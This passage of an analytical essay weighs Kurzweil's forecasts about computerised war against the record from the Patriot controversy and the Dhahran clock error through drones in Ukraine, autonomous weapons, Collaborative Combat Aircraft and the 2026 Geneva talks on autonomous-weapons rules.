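The hunt may still have helped by forcing the launch crews to hide. Launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to about one a day afterward, and both the survey and the Pentagon gave the aircraft some credit for the drop. GAO doubted this because launches did not fall on days with more sorties, and they rose again to three a day in the last week.

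### The dispute over Patriot

The Patriot was an air-defense missile that the Army had adapted to shoot down ballistic missiles, and during the war it appeared to succeed almost every time. By December 1991 the Army was claiming success against more than 80 percent of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia and more than 50 percent in Israel. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992) examined the evidence for Congress. Printed radar tracks existed for only about a fifth of the warheads the Army claimed to have destroyed. Only one track showed a Patriot detonating at its target, and it could not prove that the warhead was destroyed. In another case the Army relied on a report that there was no damage, although Saudi officers had confirmed some damage.

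Theodore Postol, a missile specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleague George Lewis studied television footage of the engagements. They found Patriots exploding well away from the Scuds and warheads exploding on the ground, and concluded that the success rate was very low and possibly zero. The Army replied that ordinary video is too slow to capture an interception. This is a fair objection to using the footage to measure near misses, because a Scud traveling at 2,000 meters per second moves about 67 meters between frames at 30 frames per second. But the video's frame rate does much less to explain footage of a warhead exploding on the ground afterwards.

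In 1992 the Army lowered its claimed success rates for the Patriot to more than 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and more than 40 percent in Israel. GAO found the strongest kind of evidence for a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. The evidence for most engagements was too poor to show whether the warhead had been destroyed, so the 9 percent figure is not an estimate of the success rate. GAO's *Desert Shield/Storm Products* later repeated that the Patriot had been less effective than first reported and that the data could not establish its true success rate. Postol made a strong case that the early claims were wrong, but a success rate of zero is harder to prove.

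### The clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The Patriot battery defending the area never fired at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal, so the computer had to cut it off. GAO's drift figures match a fraction cut off after 23 binary places, which is 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 instead of one tenth. The arithmetic then runs as follows:

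- Error per tick: 0.1 − 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds
- Ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000
- Total drift: 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds
- Distance a Scud covers in that time at about 2,000 meters per second: 687 meters

After first detecting a Scud, the Patriot's computer predicted where it should appear next and processed radar returns only from that area, called the range gate. If the Scud was not there, the system did not track it. The Army put the limit at a shift of half the gate, and the drift reached that limit, 137 meters, after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate was off by about five times the limit.

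The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 how a rounding error that made the Patriot's clock slightly slow became dangerous. The computer subtracted one clock reading from another, so the errors nearly canceled as long as both readings were wrong by nearly the same amount. Programmers then added a more accurate time conversion to help the Patriot follow fast missiles, but did not put it everywhere it was needed. As a result, the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, and the errors no longer canceled.

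Israeli crews had recorded the shift after the system had run for eight hours, and the Army had their data by February 11. The Army released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, a day after the attack.

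Kurzweil had warned in 1990 that nobody can fully test complex military systems before a war. The failure at Dhahran partly supports this, since the Patriot had never faced Scuds and its designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. But testers could have found the clock error before the war by leaving a Patriot running for four days, and the Army did carry out an endurance test afterwards.

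### What won the war

The case for technology starts with how one-sided the war was. About 795,000 coalition troops defeated a large, experienced army, and the enemy killed roughly 240 of them, fewer than one in 3,000. Lewis makes the strongest claim in *The Persian Gulf War*, that "air power won the Gulf War". General Charles Horner, who ran the air campaign, said more cautiously in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lesson Number One* that the strategy and the environment had favored air power, without making it "the only element or the supreme element".

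The bombing left many Iraqi tanks for the army to fight. In a study cited by GAO, the CIA examined 12 Iraqi divisions and estimated that aircraft had destroyed 43 percent of their 2,665 tanks before the ground attack. That figure is probably too high, since the CIA counted every tank that had not moved as destroyed, including any that had broken down. The three Republican Guard divisions, Iraq's best, lost 13 to 30 percent of their tanks.

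In "Victory Misunderstood" (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued instead that new technology was decisive because the Iraqis made serious mistakes that it let their opponents exploit. His main case was 73 Easting, a tank battle on February 26 in which American cavalry destroyed a Republican Guard force in a sandstorm with almost no losses. The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them properly into the ground. The piles could not stop a tank shell, and they showed the Americans where to aim. Iraqi commanders had also failed to post scouts far enough forward to give warning. American crews could take advantage of these mistakes because they had thermal sights, which show heat through dust and darkness.

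Biddle tested the idea with computer simulations of the battle. American losses rose sharply when he corrected the Iraqi mistakes but kept all the American technology. They also rose when he removed some of that technology but kept the mistakes. He also noted that Marines in older tanks without the best sights suffered very light losses, which is hard to explain by technology alone.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts replied in 1997 that one war, and simulations of one battle, could not support such a general theory. They have a point, since a simulation reflects its designers' assumptions about combat. But the same limit applies to anyone who draws a general lesson about technology from the Gulf War, including Kurzweil. Computers still have an important place in Biddle's account. It mainly conflicts with the idea that they replace soldiers, because Biddle argues that better equipment makes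 soldiers' skill matter more.

In 2001 Daryl Press, another political scientist, argued that the bombing had not cut off Iraqi commanders, starved their army of supplies or destroyed enough of its armor to decide the outcome. When the ground attack came, several Republican Guard and other armored divisions moved into blocking positions and fought, but they lost badly. Press concluded that coalition ground forces were so much better than Iraq's that they would have won easily without the long bombing campaign.

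Iraqi soldiers deserted and surrendered in very large numbers, which defenders of air power can cite as an effect on morale that tank counts miss. Most were front-line infantry, however, whose morale GAO thought was already very low before the bombing. Press's argument about the armored reserves is stronger, but we can only guess how they would have fought without five weeks of bombing.

None of these explanations fits well with the claim that software already mattered more than manpower and geography. The coalition had nearly six months to bring in its army, friendly ports and airfields to use, and terrain and weather that generally suited air attack.

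### Civilian deaths

Kurzweil's remark that Iraqi civilian casualties were "remarkably light" is easiest to defend if it covers only people killed directly by bombs and missiles. Human Rights Watch, in *Needless Deaths in the Gulf War* (1991), put the upper limit at about 2,500 to 3,000. The demographer Beth Daponte later estimated 3,500. These are low figures for such a heavy bombardment. Guided bombs probably helped limit deaths in the cities, but most of the tonnage fell on troops in open desert, where few civilians lived.

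Accurate weapons did not always protect civilians. On February 13, 1991, two F-117s each dropped a laser-guided bomb through the roof of a building in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad that American planners believed was a military command bunker. Several hundred civilians were sheltering inside, and most estimates of the dead run from 200 to just over 400. The bombs worked as designed, but the planners were mistaken about the building.

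Damage to Iraq's power supply probably killed far more civilians than the bombing did directly, and more slowly. According to GAO, strikes cut generating capacity from about 9,500 megawatts to about 1,000. Planners had wanted pilots to hit only transformers and switching equipment, to avoid long-term damage, but they also hit the generator halls, perhaps because nobody had told them. Without electricity, Iraq could not properly pump and clean its water or treat its sewage. Daponte estimated that about 111,000 civilians died in 1991 from the war's later effects on health, roughly 30 times her figure for direct deaths. The bombing did not cause all of those deaths, since trade sanctions and fighting in the uprisings after the war also damaged health care and supplies. Even if it caused only a tenth of them, it killed about three times as many civilians indirectly as directly.

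## What drones and autonomous weapons have shown since

Guided weapons grew from under 8 percent of American munitions in the 1991 Gulf War to a clear majority in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, 35 percent of the roughly 23,000 bombs dropped by American and NATO aircraft were guided, according to Aviation Week's *PRECISION*. For the 2003 invasion, Defense Update's *Precision Strike Weapons* gives about 66 percent for American munitions and up to 85 percent for the Royal Air Force's.

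Much of the increase came from a kit that steers an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates by satellite navigation. StrategyPage (2003) reported that output had risen from 750 kits a month to 2,000 and would soon reach 2,800. A bomb with this kit steers by its own position and does not recognize its target. The change is good evidence for Kurzweil's claim that computing was replacing firepower, but the pattern recognition he emphasized had little to do with it.

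The Predator was a surveillance drone until February 2001, when the Air Force test-fired a missile from one. That October, American crews used armed Predators in Afghanistan. According to Scientific American, no ground robots accompanied the American advance on Baghdad in 2003, but the military then acquired 12,000 of them.

### Drones in Ukraine

Most of Kurzweil's long-range predictions are for 2030 or later, so the record to late 2026 is only interim. The main evidence comes from Ukraine, where Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Both armies rely on small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry explosives and are flown into targets by pilots watching video from an onboard camera.

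Ukraine's Defense Ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026 (Rushton, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, Kyiv Independent, 2026). In September, drones accounted for 71 percent of the Russian casualties that the Ukrainian General Staff counted (32,739 of 46,230). Units record each strike on video in Delta, a military data system, and a government defense-technology body checks it.

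That is unusually good documentation for a war, but the figures come from one of the two sides. Units also earn points for verified hits and exchange them for more drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can. Video often can't show whether a wounded man survived. And if a shell wounds a soldier and a drone then hits him, the drone probably gets the credit because it had the camera.

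Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reached a similar figure for equipment. In February 2025 they estimated, from fieldwork with Ukrainian units, that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the Russian systems damaged or destroyed. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas 2026) reports a higher figure from Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defense minister, who said that drones make 95 percent of battlefield strikes. If drones make 95 percent of the strikes but cause 70 percent of the casualties, each strike by another weapon causes about eight times as many casualties as a drone strike. The two counts may not be comparable, but artillery matters more than the 95 percent figure suggests.

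### Flying weapons that find their own targets

People fly most of these drones, so the drones are weak evidence for Kurzweil's first claim, that flying weapons would be self-reliant and find their targets by machine vision. Long-range attack drones such as Iran's Shahed-136 usually fly to coordinates that a planner has entered, much as a cruise missile does, so they don't search for targets either.

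Some FPV drones now guide themselves for the last few hundred meters. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at that part of the image even if the radio link fails. The Maverick missile did much the same in 1991, at far greater cost. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reported in 2025 that onboard guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. Because a person still chooses the target, these drones are smart weapons rather than autonomous ones.

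The best-known report of an autonomous attack concerns Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces of the Tripoli government had used drones and other weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, to hunt down retreating troops a year earlier. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon with a "fire, forget and find" capability. It did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone, or show that one had been searching for targets on its own at the time, but news reports soon described the first killing by an autonomous robot. The manufacturer said an operator has to choose the target.

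Later evidence is stronger, but it comes from interested parties. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its drones had carried out small-scale attacks without a person in control. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets by itself. Ukraine had examined the hardware, which is better evidence of what the drone can do than of what it did on a given flight. The wreckage of a target does not show whether the drone or a pilot chose it.

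Autonomous weapons that attack radars are much better established. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Harpy can detect a radar by the signal it emits, but trucks and soldiers emit no comparable signal. As of late 2026, public evidence supports occasional or experimental use of drones that pick out such targets visually, but it is too limited to show how common that use is.

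Other software proposes targets to people. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said the system was a database that helped analysts, who had to check each target themselves.

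People approved the strikes and other people carried them out, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. But if the officers' account is right, the approval was close to a formality. Kurzweil's eight claims don't cover this use of computers. His closest statement is in his 1993 column, where he wrote that computers would play "a crucial role in directing battlefield strategy".

### Combat planes without pilots

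The second claim is closer to coming true than it was two years ago. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered its first Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are partly autonomous jet drones. General Atomics and Anduril will build at least 150 between them by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* that six companies will compete over the software that flies them. This fits Kurzweil's emphasis on software fairly well.

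Singsit (2026) reports in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the General Atomics aircraft has since fired an air-to-air missile from its internal bay in a test. Uncrewed jets from Turkey and Australia had already shot down target drones with missiles in late 2025. None of these tests involved an enemy trying to avoid being shot down.

The Air Force intends the new drones to work with crewed fighters, extending their reach and helping them survive, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It is also buying a new crewed fighter, the F-47. In September 2026, Boeing, which makes the F-47, was chosen to build the Navy's next fighter as well (Losey 2026, *F-47 Maker Boeing Tapped for Navy's F/A-XX Sixth-Gen Fighter*). Air forces keep such aircraft for decades, so American pilots will probably still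 be flying in combat in the 2050s.

Kurzweil qualified this claim with "particularly those closest to combat", which fits the plan to send drones ahead of the piloted jets. His reasoning fits the plan less well, because he expected uncrewed aircraft to win by making turns that would kill a pilot, whereas the Air Force mainly wants more aircraft than it could afford or would risk with people on board.

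### Tanks, ships and the ground they hold

Drones have made tanks about as vulnerable as Kurzweil expected. A Ukrainian military spokesman told reporters that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults by September 2026 because drones could reach anything within about 20 kilometers of the front. Rushton notes that drones have also taken over many of the tank's jobs. By the end of 2025, the open-source project Oryx had recorded more than 4,000 Russian tank losses from all causes, including mines, artillery and abandonment by crews. Oryx counts only losses it can see in photographs or video.

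Ukraine had almost no navy left, but in early 2024 its remotely steered explosive boats sank a Russian missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship within five weeks. Russia moved much of its Black Sea Fleet from Crimea to ports farther east. Kurzweil's exception for well-defended targets has also held up. For more than a year, American destroyers in the Red Sea shot down drones and missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement without taking a hit, often using interceptors that cost around two million dollars each.

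The date for the fourth claim, that geography would have almost no importance, has already passed, and this claim has held up worst. The range of drones has grown. The Kyiv Independent reported a Ukrainian drone attack in October 2026 on Omsk, about 2,500 kilometers from Ukraine. But such strikes have not moved the front. Russia took less than 1 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2025, with enormous losses, and its soldiers used fog and tree cover to get past drones undetected.

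Distance also shaped the American war with Iran that began in February 2026. One of the main reasons cited for not invading after the air attacks was the danger to troops within drone range of the Iranian mainland, according to i24NEWS's *Adapting to drone warfare* (2026). Cheap drones made geography matter more by making it more dangerous to be close to Iran.

### Lasers, and fights that last seconds

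Laser weapons have arrived later than Kurzweil thought likely, and in a modest role. In December 2025, Israel's Defense Ministry delivered to the military the first operational Iron Beam, a laser of about 100 kilowatts designed to destroy rockets, mortar shells and drones at ranges of up to about 10 kilometers. Weaker Israeli lasers had already shot down Hezbollah drones in 2024. Britain's DragonFire shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometers per hour in trials announced in November 2025, and the Royal Navy plans to have it on a destroyer in 2027.

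A laser shot uses a few dollars' worth of electricity (Britain estimates about £10 for DragonFire), which makes lasers attractive against cheap drones. But the beam has to stay on one spot until it burns through, and cloud, rain and dust weaken it. If each drone takes five seconds, one laser can destroy at most 12 a minute. Lasers are useful for air defense, but calling them "perfected" would overstate what they can do, and no country is known to have fielded a particle-beam weapon.

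The sixth claim, that machines would settle encounters in seconds, is right about missile defense. In January 2024 a Houthi missile came within about a mile of the American destroyer *Gravely* before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. At 600 miles per hour, a missile covers that mile in six seconds. The Phalanx can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew switches it to automatic. It entered service in 1980, so Kurzweil was partly describing an existing weapon.

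Automated weapons that react this quickly can also hit friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. A Pentagon advisory board later criticized how automatically the batteries operated and how far their crews had learned to trust the software.

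Most of the fighting in Ukraine is much slower. An FPV drone pilot may follow a vehicle or a single soldier for minutes. Human reflexes still decide many of these encounters, and units prize skilled pilots.

### Jamming and the radio link

Kurzweil was right that communications would be critical. In 2023 Watling and Reynolds estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the pilot loses the video feed or control. In 2025 they found that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and jamming was one of several reasons.

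In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fiber, and Ukraine followed. The fiber carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam or detect. The spool adds weight, the fiber can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range, often to between 10 and 20 kilometers. The method resembles an older one, since armies have steered antitank missiles through wires since the 1950s.

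Kurzweil worried that an enemy could take control of such weapons, but both sides have mostly cut the link between drone and operator instead. The closest thing to a takeover is spoofing, which uses false satellite signals to mislead a drone about its position. Ukraine has diverted many Shahed-type drones this way. Iran claimed to have captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone by similar means in 2011, although American officials blamed a malfunction.

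Kurzweil forecast both radio-controlled weapons and fights too fast for people, and jamming also helps to reconcile the two. In Ukraine, the pressure for onboard guidance has come less from the speed of combat than from jamming of the radio link. A drone that loses contact with its pilot 300 meters from a target must finish the attack on its own or fail.

### Casualties

So far, Kurzweil's hope for wars with relatively few casualties looks badly misplaced. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million military casualties in Ukraine, including as many as 325,000 deaths, and that Ukraine had suffered 500,000 to 600,000 casualties. By September, *Russia's Soldiers Are Increasingly Dying Instead of Being Wounded*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, put the Russian total above 1.5 million.

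It also reported commanders' estimates that up to 70 percent of Russian casualties were now deaths. In earlier wars, armies commonly counted about three wounded for each soldier killed. The commanders have an interest in a high number, but a higher share of deaths is plausible because drones can return to a wounded soldier and attack anyone who tries to evacuate him.

Kurzweil was thinking mainly of civilians, but accurate weapons protect them only when the attacker is trying to avoid hitting them. United Nations monitors verified about 2,500 civilian deaths and 12,100 injuries in Ukraine in 2025, the highest yearly total since 2022. Long-range missiles and drones caused many of these casualties, but short-range drones killed nearly 600 people. Their pilots usually see whom they are attacking. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians in Kherson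 province were crimes against humanity.

In Gaza, where Israel has used precision weapons heavily, the Health Ministry's count of the dead passed 70,000 in November 2025. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, but its lists include many thousands of women and children. *Killing in the Intelligence Age*, an undergraduate history thesis from the University of California, Santa Barbara, argues that accurate weapons have widened the range of targets that armies attack without reducing civilian deaths. For example, if each strike kills half as many bystanders but an army makes four times as many strikes, twice as many bystanders die. The thesis cannot show how many people would have died under less accurate bombing, and the number might well have been higher. Still, Kurzweil wrote as though accuracy would improve while the number of targets stayed the same.

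### Cheap drones and missing infantry

Kurzweil imagined advanced societies pulling ahead with increasingly sophisticated machines, but he did not foresee how much poorer armies would gain from cheap ones. When American forces attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, they used a new one-way attack drone called LUCAS in combat for the first time. *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (Simkins, 2026) reports that American engineers reverse-engineered it from the Shahed-136. *The American Shahed* (Prentis, 2026) reports that by July the United States was also using one-way sea drones against Iran.

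This is awkward for Kurzweil's political argument as well as his military one. He expected closed societies to fall behind, yet here the United States copied a weapon from a country that censors its internet. (Iran did build the Shahed largely from imported commercial parts, many of them American, so open societies had a hand in it.)

A LUCAS drone costs about $35,000. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) cites an estimate of $4.5 billion for the first 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or $30 million each. The price of one would buy about 850 LUCAS drones. The two do different jobs, and a jet that can fight other aircraft and return may be worth the price. But in Ukraine, cheap drones have changed the fighting because an army can lose thousands in a week and carry on.

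Whether machines are replacing soldiers is harder to judge. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, the best support yet for the idea that computing can substitute for manpower. But Ukraine relies on machines because it is short of infantry, and its commanders would take more soldiers if they could get them. Russia still captures ground by sending men forward on foot, often in very small groups, and artillery still supports both armies. *The illusion of the easy war* (Geist Pinfold, 2026), an opinion article, uses the examples of Ukraine and Iran to argue that technology is no substitute for resolve on the battlefield.

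### Rules on human control

No treaty specifically bans or regulates autonomous weapons, although the laws of war apply to them. In the United States, the main policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

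Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. One proposal would have had them negotiate a binding protocol by 2028.

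The conference works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another through the last night to win over Russia and the United States. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both phrases were removed by 3:30 on Saturday morning. Members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold favors a treaty and blames both countries, though in his account the last objections came from Russia. Ziegler (2026) also reports, in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, that the conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.
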